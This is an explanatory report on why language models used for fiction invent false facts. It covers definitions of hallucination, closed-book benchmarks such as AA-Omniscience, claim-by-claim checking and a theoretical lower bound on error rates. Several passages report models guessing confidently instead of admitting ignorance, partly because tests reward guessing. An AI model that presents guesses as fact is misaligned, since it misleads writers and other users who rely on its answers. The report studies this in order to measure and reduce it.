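# Why some language models used for fiction invent more facts than others, and why the subject matters

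## Invented stories and invented facts

A large language model writes text by predicting which word is likely to come next, based on the words so far. People use these models to write fiction, including short stories, chapters of novels, and role-play, in which the user and the model each speak for a character. Fiction requires invention, but a model may also get facts about the real world wrong. It may give the wrong date for a battle, or include a medicine in a story set before its discovery, and write these errors as confidently as it writes dialogue. Researchers usually call such errors hallucinations. Some models make many more of them than others, and a model that does well in one subject may do badly in another.

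### How a model produces text

The program first splits the text it receives, the prompt, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then computes a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, with one factor for each token w:

P(reply | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × P(w₃ | prompt, w₁, w₂) × …

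Each factor measures how well a token fits the text before it, not whether the finished sentence is true. The model tends to produce a true statement only where training has made it more probable than the false ones that would also fit.

In *“Hallucinating” AIs Sound Creative, but Let’s Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, Oliver Bown asked GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, to complete the title of a 2004 paper by Keith Downing that begins "Development and the". GPT-4 supplied "Baldwin Effect: Evolution by Any Other Name?" The words after the colon belong to a different paper, on alternative models of biological evolution. They suit the subject well, which is presumably why the model produced them, and a reader could easily miss the mistake.

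Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection that includes novels and encyclopaedias. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude assistant, describes the result as a predictor that can simulate many characters, both real and fictional. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples to shape behaviour or style, using helpful replies for an assistant or stories for a storytelling model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a person or another program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anthropic considers it useful to think of the finished assistant as another character that the model learned to simulate. If this view is right, the model produces a villain's speech and an answer about medieval history by much the same process.

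### Four kinds of statement

In a made-up example, a user is drafting a novel about the battle of Waterloo. In an earlier chapter, the hero's brother, Pieter, lost his left arm at Leipzig. The user asks a model to set a scene in a field hospital on 18 June 1815. The model writes a scene in which a nurse named Anna Veldkamp holds the lantern while a surgeon puts a wounded drummer to sleep with ether and amputates his leg. Pieter stands in the doorway, wringing his hands.

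The user then asks whether the date and the ether are accurate. The model replies that both are, because the battle took place on that day and army surgeons had been giving ether before amputations for about ten years. It adds that a surgeon at the farm of Mont-Saint-Jean counted the amputated legs in chalk on a barn door until the rain washed the marks away.

The date is right. The other statements fall into four kinds.

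| Statement | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anna Veldkamp held the lantern | Requested invention | The user asked for a scene, and a scene needs people |
| By 1815 surgeons had used ether for ten years | False claim about the real world | Surgeons took up ether only in the 1840s |
| Pieter wrings his hands | Contradiction of the story's own facts | He has one hand |
| A surgeon kept count in chalk | Claim that nobody can check | No record could confirm or refute it |

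Requested invention is made-up content that the user asked for, such as a character or a plot, and is not an error. Fabrication is a specific false claim about the real world that the model presents as true. In the example, only the statement about ten years of ether is a fabrication.

In the scene, the ether is part of a story, and some novelists would want the anachronism, but in the answer it is a claim about the medicine of 1815. Historical fiction blurs the line between story and claim, because a user who never asked might have published the scene believing the ether was accurate. A direct question makes clear what the model is presenting as true, so factual questions are easier to score than scenes.

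Contradicting a story is different from making a false claim, and a model can contradict a story by saying something true. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the supplied text dates the founding of Google to 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but contradicts the text. A novelist who had deliberately moved Waterloo to 1816 would have the same problem with a model that kept writing 1815.

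### Competing definitions

Researchers have no single definition of hallucination (Brunello, 2026, *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*). The word entered the field through machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for anything in a summary that the original document did not support, even if it was true. When people began asking models questions without supplying a document, it came to mean fluent statements that are factually wrong. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces this history and illustrates the disagreement with an example about Sherlock Holmes. The prompt gives Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, the user asks where he lives, and the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might count that answer as a hallucination,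 while a researcher who studies factual questions might not.

Some definitions of hallucination cover all unsupported content. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, include content that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence", and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) includes information that is "not fully grounded or verifiable". *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a narrower definition, "plausible yet nonfactual content". Under the narrower definition, the model's answer about Waterloo contains one error, the ether. The broad definitions add the chalk marks, because nothing supports them. A broad definition applied uncritically to the scene itself would also count Anna Veldkamp as a hallucination.

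Liu and colleagues propose to settle such cases by making the standard explicit. Whoever scores an output must first name a reference world (a document, a database, the real world), state which part of it the model can see, and decide which source takes precedence when two disagree. The scorer then labels each claim true, false or unknown, and an output hallucinates if at least one claim is false. A claim about the population of Freedonia, a country in a Marx Brothers film, is labeled unknown. This approach suits fiction well because the novel and the real world can each serve as a reference without interfering with the other.

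Liu and colleagues define hallucination too narrowly for this report. They reserve the word for a wrong internal picture of the world, and exclude cases in which training has led a model to answer confidently despite its own uncertainty. Their formal rule tests only whether a claim is false, so it could not distinguish these cases. The novelist could not distinguish them either, because the false statement about ether is the same in both, so this report uses "fabrication" for both.

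A difference in terminology may confuse readers of the literature. *HAD* (2025), a classification of hallucinations, uses "fact fabrication" for unverifiable information with no basis in real-world knowledge, and puts contradictions of known facts in a separate category. It does not count creative fiction as fact fabrication or treat it as a fault.

### Creativity and error

Researchers have long disagreed, by the standards of this field, about whether imagination requires fabrication. Alansari and Luqman describe creativity as deliberate and directed at a goal, whereas a hallucination is typically unintended by both the designer and the user. They add that creative work need not sacrifice accuracy, but they acknowledge that the distinction is not always clear, because writers sometimes value a false output for the ideas in it. Ted Selker draws a similar distinction in *Fantasy, the Restrained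 AI Cousin of Hallucination*, published in Communications of the ACM. He says that confabulation fills the gaps between known things with plausible filler, while fantasy explores the possibilities of an imaginary world.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested that hallucinations were a good thing because GPT's strength lay in creativity. Bown disagrees, arguing that people can be creative without getting their facts wrong because they evaluate ideas as well as generate them, and can explore possibilities without mistaking them for fact. He thinks GPT is good at generating ideas but still needs a person to judge them. He also dislikes the word "hallucination" because it implies that the model has checked its facts at other times. In his view, the model produces true and false sentences by the same process. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes the opposite side from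 Bown on creativity, stating that "Improvisation requires hallucination."

Bown's argument is about people, so it doesn't settle how the two abilities are related in models. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on 79 general-purpose models in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*. Each model received the same 80 creative tasks, and a program scored every output twice, once for novelty that the prompt permitted and once for unsupported invention. In the story tasks, the prompt supplied a sheet of facts and constraints. Models that scored higher on storytelling added less unsupported detail, with a rank correlation of −0.66 (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). When each type of imagination was compared with each type of error, 23 correlations passed the statistical checks, and 22 of those were negative.

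This is evidence against the idea that better invention must bring more error, but weaker evidence for Tang and colleagues' conclusion that imagination is an "antidote" to hallucination. The −0.66 figure uses a storytelling score that is lowered when a story breaks its constraints, though the figure is still −0.60 without that adjustment. Human ratings showed a much weaker overall link between imagination and hallucination (−0.14) than the program's ratings did (−0.41). The story tasks also measure departures from a fact sheet, so they are closer to the example of Pieter's missing arm than to the history of ether. The panel contains no fiction-tuned models, meaning models with further training on stories, role-play or creative-writing preferences.

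### Where an error comes from

A cause of error is model-side if it lies in the model's training or weights (the numbers set during training). A false statement in a reply can also have three other causes.

The prompt is the most familiar cause of invented facts. In *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025) tested questions containing a false hint, such as one about the Swiss capital "which I think is Geneva". Across the old open models they tested, such as LLaMA 2, vague or misleading prompts produced hallucinations in 38.3% of outputs, compared with 18.1% for prompts that told the model to reason step by step. *HACK* (2025) describes how typing errors or an assigned persona in the prompt can lead a model to answer wrongly even when it has the correct knowledge. Role-play normally assigns the model a persona, so this matters more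 for fiction than for most uses.

Errors can also come from supplied text. If the novelist pastes in research notes that put ether in the surgeon's kit by 1805, a model that repeats them is copying someone else's mistake. The remaining source is the sampling settings, which control how the program picks a token from the probabilities. One setting, temperature, makes unlikely words more or less likely to be chosen. The same model with the same prompt may give the right date on one run and a wrong one on the next.

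Published schemes draw these boundaries differently. In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) sort causes by stage into data, training and inference (when the model is used). They place contradictory prompts and sampling under inference, but also a model that gives an exact population for Atlantis. That last error is model-side in the sense used here, because no setting or document supplied the number. Anh-Hoang and colleagues instead count sampling as part of the model. Keeping it separate is useful because users can easily change the temperature but can't change the weights. Anh-Hoang and colleagues still offer a good test for a model-side error, which is to reword the question several ways and suspect the model if the false answer survives every version.

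Model-side fabrication has two components. The model lacks the correct answer, and it gives a wrong one instead of saying that it does not know. Researchers can measure the second component separately, as a guess rate.

### Models that people use for fiction

Many writers use a general assistant such as Claude, which Anthropic trains to converse, respond warmly and have good character. The same product that drafts a chapter will also answer a question about field surgery. Role-play services such as Character.AI present the user with a character, often one that another user wrote. The operator usually adds its own instructions and chooses the sampling settings, and the user sees neither, so an error in such a chat is hard to trace to the model.

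Open models tuned for fiction give users more control, since anyone can download the weights and run them with their own settings. One recent example, described on a page at the model-hosting company FriendliAI, was trained on 42,366 role-play sessions between human writers. Its developer reports livelier language and better narrative flow, but warns that the model often fails if the context is empty or badly written. The page also lists a "slightly elevated hallucination rate", which the developer finds "not as annoying when worded fancily".

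No figure supports that remark. The developer measured how well the model predicted 256 conversations held back from training, and checked 160 test outputs to see whether it had learned to end its turn in the right place. Neither check tested whether the model gets facts right. The word "hallucination" on the page could as easily refer to contradictions within a story, such as a character regaining a lost arm, as to factual errors, such as surgeons using ether at Waterloo.

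## How fabrication rates are measured

The developer of that role-play model could have measured its factual errors by asking it many questions with known answers. Researchers call a question closed-book if the model has to answer it from memory, without documents or a search tool. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a large closed-book test, and *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how its first version worked. The test counts right answers, wrong answers and admissions of ignorance separately, while many tests report only the share of right answers.

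### A closed-book test step by step

The first version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, humanities and social sciences, health, law, software engineering, and a combined domain for science, engineering and mathematics. Artificial Analysis chose the domains for their economic importance and avoided trivia. It also preferred recent sources, which makes the test more useful for judging models used for tax advice than for historical fiction.

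A program built on GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, writes the questions from authoritative publications. It then revises or deletes any that are ambiguous or make sense only to someone who has the source. One draft question was which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Several cases have, so the program narrowed the question to a 2020 Privy Council case. It deleted a question about how much a certain mine would produce at a copper price of 70 cents a pound. Every remaining question has one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number. Artificial Analysis also tested the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the set was hard enough.

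The model being tested receives the question, its topic and an instruction to give only the answer. It is also told that if it doesn't know, it should say so, because that is better than a wrong answer. Without this second instruction, a model that answered every question might only be doing what the user seemed to want.

A different model then grades the reply against a reference answer and returns one of four verdicts. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the verdicts with a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke in millions of British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8.

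| Reply | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 24.8 | Correct |
| 25 | Partially correct |
| 28.0 | Incorrect |
| Not certain without checking a reliable source | Not attempted |

Each model answers each question once. Jackson and colleagues repeated the test ten times with a sample of models and found that the overall score hardly changed.

### From verdicts to rates

Let c be the number of correct answers, p the partially correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the abstentions. They add up to N, the number of questions. Jackson and colleagues define three measures:

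accuracy = c / N

index = 100 × (c − i) / N

guess rate = i / (p + i + a)

Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. It also reports an index that runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones.

Two more quantities follow from the same counts. The knowledge gap is the share of questions that the model does not answer correctly, (p + i + a) / N, which is 1 minus the accuracy. The wrong-answer share is i / N. Multiplying the knowledge gap by the guess rate cancels the term p + i + a:

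(p + i + a) / N × i / (p + i + a) = i / N

wrong-answer share = knowledge gap × guess rate

This identity holds for any model and any set of questions. A model that fails to answer half the questions correctly, and guesses instead of declining on 40% of those, gives wrong answers to 20% of all questions. So does a model that fails on only a quarter but guesses on 80% of those. The first model would benefit most from knowing more, and the second from guessing less often.

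The test can't see whether a right answer came from knowledge or luck, so lucky guesses count as knowledge. Suppose a model knows the answers to 30% of the questions, guesses on 80% of the rest, and gets one guess in ten right. Its accuracy comes out at 35.6%. Its measured guess rate is 78.3%, slightly below the true 80%, because the successful guesses have dropped out of the count. If g is the true share of unknown questions on which a model guesses and r is the share of guesses that succeed, then:

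measured guess rate = g × (1 − r) / (1 − g × r)

The distortion is small when the answer is an obscure name or date, because guesses rarely succeed. On yes-or-no questions, where half the guesses would succeed, the same model's measured guess rate would be only 67%.

Caution distorts the figures the other way, since a model that withholds something it knows appears to have a larger knowledge gap than it really has. The grading instructions include an example about a philosophical thought experiment involving fake barns, which comes from Carl Ginet. A model replies that it doesn't know who proposed the experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The grader must mark this reply as not attempted, even though it includes the correct name.

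### The results of November 2025

Artificial Analysis tested 36 models for the launch, and only three had an index above zero. The launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), ranked Claude 4.1 Opus first, followed by GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4. These models are now old, but their scores show how the measures can conflict. Artificial Analysis published the accuracy and guess rate in the table, and the other columns are calculated from those two. The calculations leave partially correct answers out of the count of answers given.

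| Model | Accuracy | Guess rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

The ranking of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku depends on the denominator. GPT-5's guess rate was three times Haiku's, and it got more than twice as many of all the questions wrong. But among the questions each model answered, Haiku got a slightly larger share wrong. Haiku usually abstained, but it also gave far fewer correct answers, so its errors made up a larger share of the answers it gave.

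The two-point difference in the last column is too small to rely on. One model attempted only 42% of the questions, and the next lowest attempted 65%. Haiku's right and wrong answers add up to 38% of the questions, so it was almost certainly the model that attempted 42%, with partially correct answers to about 4% of the questions. Counting those lowers the share of its answers that were wrong to 52%. For GPT-5, that share must be between 49% and 56%, depending on how many of its answers were partially correct. The two models were therefore about equally unreliable when they answered.

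The right denominator depends on what someone wants to find out. A novelist deciding whether to trust an answer a model has given needs the share of answers that are wrong. A developer checking whether training has made a model more prone to guessing needs the guess rate. The wrong-answer share estimates how many errors a user will get by asking a fixed list of questions and accepting every answer.

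The index also reflects a judgement about how heavily to penalise wrong answers. It subtracts a full point for each, which puts Haiku at about −6, ahead of GPT-5 at about −10. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version might subtract only half a point, which would put GPT-5 at about 14 and Haiku at about 5. GPT-5 ranks higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.83 of the credit for a right one, and Haiku ranks higher when it is above that. A writer who looks up every fact before publication might set the penalty well below that level, while one who never checks might set it much higher.

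At the full penalty, a model that declined every question would score zero and rank fourth among the 36. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, though no model came close to declining every question.

Among the tested models with public weights, larger ones tended to answer more questions correctly, but they didn't consistently guess less. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model from Meta, had a guess rate of 51% and a better index than larger versions of Kimi K2, according to Artificial Analysis. Models that scored high on general tests of ability didn't always have a good index, and the leading model differed by domain.

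In a later pair of OpenAI models, the guess rate changed while accuracy stayed almost the same. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a guess rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, without any loss of accuracy. The identity implies that the share of all questions answered wrongly fell by at least about 45%. A test that reported only accuracy would not have shown this improvement.

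Artificial Analysis selected questions that are hard for strong models, so these percentages are not error rates for everyday use. The models Jackson and colleagues name are general-purpose, so the results are not direct evidence about fiction-tuned models.

### Version 1.1

Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of its test in October 2026, with 3,000 questions on the same number of topics as before. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's methods page, the revision removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 that the company had published. It also added new questions and corrected some that were ambiguous or contained errors. A different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, now grades the answers.

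On 1 November 2026, the results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, listed these leaders:

| Measure | Leading model | Score | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index (now called the net score) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
| Guess rate (lower is better) | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% |

Fable 5.1 came third by net score, which is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers. Its net score was 46 and its knowledge gap was 32%, so it answered about 68% of the questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly, which makes its guess rate about 69%. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly and about 5% incorrectly. Fable 5.1 therefore gave more correct answers, but also more than four times as many wrong ones.

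Gemini 4 Argon had an even lower guess rate, 4%, but it wasn't among the top three by net score. To rank that low, it must have answered no more than about half the questions correctly. A model that rarely guesses can therefore still have large gaps in its knowledge, and a novelist might find such a model safe but often unhelpful.

Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores across the two versions. For example, a model might answer 3,600 of 6,000 questions correctly and 1,200 wrongly, and abstain on the other 1,200. Its accuracy is 60% and its index is 40. If the company deletes 1,000 easy questions that the model answered correctly, accuracy falls to 52%, the index falls to 28, and the share of wrong answers rises from 20% to 24%, even though the model has not changed. Its guess rate stays at 50% because that measure ignores correct answers, but new questions, corrected references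 and a new grader could change the guess rate too.

The company has published a sample of the new questions, so the developer of a fiction-tuned model can run part of the test. Across 86 models, overall scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, and the public scores were on average 0.2 points lower. However, Jackson and colleagues cautioned that the earlier public sample was too small to compare single domains.

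### Checking longer texts claim by claim

Each question in a closed-book test covers one fact, but a user may want a biography, an essay or several pages of historical background. Marking the whole text right or wrong is of little use, so researchers divide it into separate claims and check each one.

A model might write, "Dominique Jean Larrey, a French military surgeon born in 1766, was captured by the Prussians at Waterloo and died in 1852." That sentence contains at least four claims. Larrey was a French military surgeon, he was born in 1766, and the Prussians captured him at Waterloo, but he died in 1842. Three of these four claims are true, so the sentence scores 75%.

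Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach in *FActScore*, using biographies written by models. They split the biographies into claims that each state one piece of information, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and reported the share that it supported. ChatGPT scored 58%. The score depends on the reference source, because a true claim that Wikipedia omits counts as unsupported.

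In *Long-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) replaced Wikipedia with web searches. In their system, SAFE, a language model splits the text into claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, changing "he died in 1852" to "Dominique Jean Larrey died in 1852". It sets aside irrelevant claims, runs web searches on the rest, and labels each one as supported or not supported by the results. SAFE agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE to be right in 76, so the human ratings were an imperfect standard.

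The share of supported claims favours short texts. A model could score 100% by making one safe claim and stopping. Wei and colleagues therefore combine two quantities. If a text has S supported and U unsupported claims, and a reader wants K supported ones, then:

precision = S / (S + U)

recall = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With K set at 64, a text with ten claims, all supported, scores 0.27, while a text with 72 supported claims and eight unsupported ones scores 0.95. Ranking the second text higher may be sensible for a reader who wants a thorough account and will check it, but the scores give little indication of which text is safer to copy into a novel.

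FActScore and SAFE work best on texts that consist almost entirely of factual statements. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) is designed for more varied texts and extracts only verifiable claims, leaving out content such as advice and opinion. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses one small model trained to extract and check all the claims in a text together, and it ran 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore. The two systems' scores had a correlation of 0.94 for whole models but 0.80 for individual texts, so VeriFastScore is a better guide to which model fabricates more than to how many errors one chapter contains.

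Length also affects the number of errors. If a model gets a share e of its claims wrong and makes n claims, the expected number of wrong claims is n × e. At a rate of 2%, a reply with five claims contains 0.1 errors on average, and one with 50 claims contains one. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one is:

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

The formula gives about a 10% chance of at least one error in a text with five claims, and 64% in a text with fifty. Real errors tend to cluster, because a model that knows little about a person may get several facts about them wrong. Clustering makes an entirely correct text more likely than the formula suggests, but doesn't change the average number of errors.

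Counting the texts that contain at least one error makes a model that writes long replies look worse than one that writes short replies, even if the same share of their claims is false. The definition by Liu and colleagues has this effect because it classes an output as a hallucination if it contains even one false claim. This matters for fiction-tuned models because their developers often want long, detailed prose, and an increase in errors per reply could come entirely from longer replies.

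### Tests that supply a document

Other tests give the model a document and check whether the document supports everything in the model's output. Researchers call this property faithfulness. Tang and colleagues' story tasks, which came with fact sheets, were tests of this kind.

Artificial Analysis runs 120 of the legal tasks devised by Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers. The latest version checks each piece of work against the task's source documents and gives no credit if it contains even one material hallucination, however good the rest is. In GDP.pdf, a test of long business and professional documents, the grading model receives the reply and a list of criteria but not the documents, according to Artificial Analysis. It could therefore miss a made-up detail that no criterion covers.

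These tests measure an ability novelists need in a model, since one that can stay within a document can probably follow the outline of a novel too. They measure little of the model's factual knowledge. A model that never learned when surgeons began using ether could score perfectly if the document gave the date. A high closed-book score also does not guarantee that a model will follow a document that contradicts what it learned in training. Researchers may report a "hallucination rate" from either kind of test, so a reader has to find out what the graders compared the output with before comparing two figures.

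### Errors in the grading and the questions

A grading model can also make mistakes. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash for the first version of AA-Omniscience because it agreed with human grading more closely than three other models did. They don't report how often it was wrong.

The grading instructions leave room for inconsistency. A reply of 100.2 million is correct if the reference answer is 100 million, but a reply of 28.1 million is only partially correct if the reference is 28 million. In another example, 1.75 metres is accepted for a person 1.73 metres tall, although the instructions require numbers to be right to the last significant figure. A software version of "1.5" is incorrect when the reference is "1.5.0", even though it seems to fit the description of a partially correct answer. Moving a reply from partially correct to incorrect raises the guess rate without changing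 the knowledge gap, while moving one from correct to partially correct widens the knowledge gap.

Grading mistakes matter more as models improve. Suppose a grader marks 3% of right answers as wrong and 3% of wrong answers as right. For a model that gets 39% of questions right and 49% wrong, the mistakes nearly cancel, and the measured wrong-answer share is still about 49%. For a model that gets 60% right and 5% wrong, the measured share is about 6.7%, a third too high, and the measured guess rate is 16% instead of 12.5%. Faulty reference answers can also inflate the measured share, because the test then counts a right answer as a fabrication. The corrections in version 1.1 show that some of the original questions had errors.

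A grader might also favour models from its own developer. On some other tests, Artificial Analysis uses three judges from different companies to reduce this risk. AA-Omniscience has a single grader, now an OpenAI model, which also grades OpenAI's own models. The risk is probably smaller here, since comparing a short answer with a reference depends less on taste than judging an essay does.

A single model, GPT-5, also wrote, filtered and revised all the questions in the first version. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may suit other models of the GPT-5 family, and they propose using several models to write future questions. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, but it might have done so on questions from any source, so the result doesn't show that the wording helped it. The researchers also note that all the questions are in English and that many of the sources come from English-speaking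 countries, so the scores may not apply to a novelist writing about, say, nineteenth-century Java.

### Facts inside a story

There is no standard test for real-world claims embedded in fiction, and the methods for longer texts do not transfer easily to it. In the scene from Waterloo, a system like SAFE would find no support for Anna Veldkamp and her lantern and count them against the model. A system that first removed everything fictional might also remove the ether. A human grader would need to know both medical history and what the author wanted.

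A direct question about ether is easier to score than a scene, but the answer does not show whether the model will use what it knows when it writes fiction. Scores on such closed-book questions are therefore only indirect evidence of how accurate the facts in a model's fiction are.

Abstention is also hard to recognise in a story. A narrator would rarely say that the date of the first ether operation is uncertain. A careful model would leave the anaesthetic out, and the reader would not know it had avoided a guess. AA-Omniscience can count abstentions because it uses a fixed list of questions. A scene has no such list, so even a grader who found every false claim in it could not work out the guess rate.

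## Why some subjects produce more invented facts

A model may give the right date for Waterloo but invent a birthday for a surgeon who served there, because thousands of documents give the date of the battle and perhaps one gives the surgeon's birthday. Some subjects contain many more rarely recorded facts than others, so a model's knowledge gap varies by subject. Its guess rate can also vary by subject.

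### Facts with and without a pattern

A model can work out some facts that its training data does not contain. For example, a model that has learned how the calendar works can infer the day of the week from a battle's date. Other facts are arbitrary, such as a surgeon's birthday, the name of a court case, the title of a journal article, or the version of a program that introduced a feature. The model can't infer these from other facts, so it has to learn each of them from text.

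In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. Models seldom make such mistakes about facts that appear often in the training text, such as Einstein's birthday.

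Models can also get facts wrong when a rule determines the answer. Asked how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "two" or "three" in all ten trials. The correct answer is one, and DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, finds it by spelling out the word. Reasoning can fix this kind of error, but it can't supply a birthday the model never learned.

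Most subjects contain both facts that can be inferred and facts that have to be remembered. A lawyer can often decide whether testimony is admissible by applying a general rule, but has to remember the name of the case that established the rule. A novelist can infer that an army of 1815 moved its guns with horses, but can't infer the name of a particular horse.

### Producing a true statement and recognising one

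Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate for pretrained models, starting from the idea that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. A model that reliably produces true statements must give them higher probabilities than false ones, so anyone could use those probabilities to tell the two apart. If the probabilities don't separate them, the model will produce some false statements.

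To make this precise, they imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are plausible errors chosen at random. The model's probabilities serve as the judge. If a question has E plausible wrong answers, the judge accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. For birthdays, ignoring leap years, E is 364. The result is:

generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − V/E − δ

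Here V is the number of acceptable answers, which is two for a birthday (the right date and "I don't know"). The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is.

For example, suppose a model has learned the birthday asked for in 80% of questions. In the other 20% it has no information, so it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The judge therefore rejects every date for these people, including the right one. It misjudges 20% of the true statements and none of the false ones, which is 10% of the whole test. Doubling this gives 20%, and subtracting V/E leaves a minimum error rate of about 19.5%. When the same model generates answers, it gives a wrong date 364 times out of 365 for the birthdays it hasn't learned, so about 19.9% of all its answers are wrong, just above the minimum.

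### Facts that appear only once

Nobody knows what share of future questions will be about facts missing from the training data, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate such quantities from the share of observations that occur only once. If a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds, and 200 of them are the only bird of their species on the list, about one in five of the next birds she sees will probably belong to a species she has not yet recorded.

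The same reasoning applies to birthdays. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in a very large training set are the only statement of that person's birthday. Then about 20% of further questions, drawn in the same way, will be about people whose birthdays are not in the training set. A calibrated pretrained model that always names a date should get at least about 20% of the answers wrong.

The 20% is a share of statements, not of people, so a famous birthday that appears 500 times counts 500 times in the total. The facts that appear once in the training data serve only to estimate how many facts are missing from it. The bound does not imply that the model will fail to reproduce the facts that appear once.

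In full, if N is the number of training examples and s is the share that occur once, then with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The term containing N allows for chance and is large when the training set is small. With 1,000 examples it is about 2.4, so the theorem gives no useful minimum. It falls to 0.12 with a million examples and to 0.005 with a billion. If s is 20% and there are a billion birthday statements, the minimum error rate is 18.9% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model can achieve an error rate no higher than about s, so for a large training set this minimum is close to the highest that could be proved.

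The theorem assumes that each answer is random, is independent of the others, and can be written in only one way. It also assumes that the training data contain no false statements, although Kalai and colleagues expect errors in real data to push the rate higher. Questions must also come up as often in use as in training. A novelist who asks mainly about obscure surgeons will run into more gaps in the model's knowledge than the bound suggests, and one who asks only about Napoleon and Wellington will run into far fewer.

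The remaining condition is calibration, which δ measures. δ covers all the answers to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives those answers and how often they occur in the training distribution. If the two differ, scaling the model's probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, so Kalai and colleagues expect pretraining to make δ small. They reproduce an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining. Later reinforcement learning can make calibration worse.

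### Why abstention escapes the bound

Suppose the model names the right date for the 80% of questions it can answer and says "I don't know" to the rest. It makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. If every training example names a date, the model's confident answers, including "I don't know", make up 100% of its output but only 80% of the training distribution. So δ is 20%, and the theorem's minimum error rate falls to zero.

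A pretrained model is unlikely to abstain by itself, because it learns to imitate text in which people mostly state dates. Fine-tuning can teach it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a fixed table of answers and a calculator could avoid hallucinating by answering "I don't know" to everything else. They attribute the guessing that persists in finished assistants to how tests award marks, an explanation separate from this theorem.

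For arbitrary facts, the share a model doesn't know is roughly at least as large as the share that appears only once in its training data. How many of those unknown facts lead to wrong answers depends on how often the model guesses.

### What the training data contained

A model can get a fact wrong even when the fact is in its training data. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) examined this in *HALoGEN* by searching training text for the facts their models got wrong. They tested 14 old models, up to GPT-4 and Llama 3, on 10,923 prompts across nine tasks, including writing biographies, summarising news and importing software packages. Programs or other models checked about 150,000 outputs.

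The causes differed between tasks. When models named the wrong college for a US senator, the training text often included a Wikipedia article with the right one. When they made up a software package, its name often appeared in the training text, sometimes as a private file in someone's project. The training text contained the names of 21 of the 29 packages Llama-3 70B invented. When models described a meeting between two historical figures who could not have met, the two names rarely appeared together in any document.

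The bound covers only facts missing from the training data, so errors about the senators' colleges are additional. But the search was limited because most of the developers had not published their training data. Ravichander and colleagues used a public collection of web pages as a stand-in for Llama's, and finding a name in it does not prove that the model learned the name there.

Three of the tasks are relevant to historical fiction. In the biography task, the researchers used the FActScore method to check claims about 682 people. In the reference task, they asked for academic references supporting a false claim, such as that chloroquine can cure coronavirus. In the meeting task, they asked about meetings between well-known people whose lives did not overlap, such as "the famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt".

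| Model | Biographical claims unsupported | Requests for references answered | References not found | Impossible meetings accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13% | 48% | 33% | 0% |
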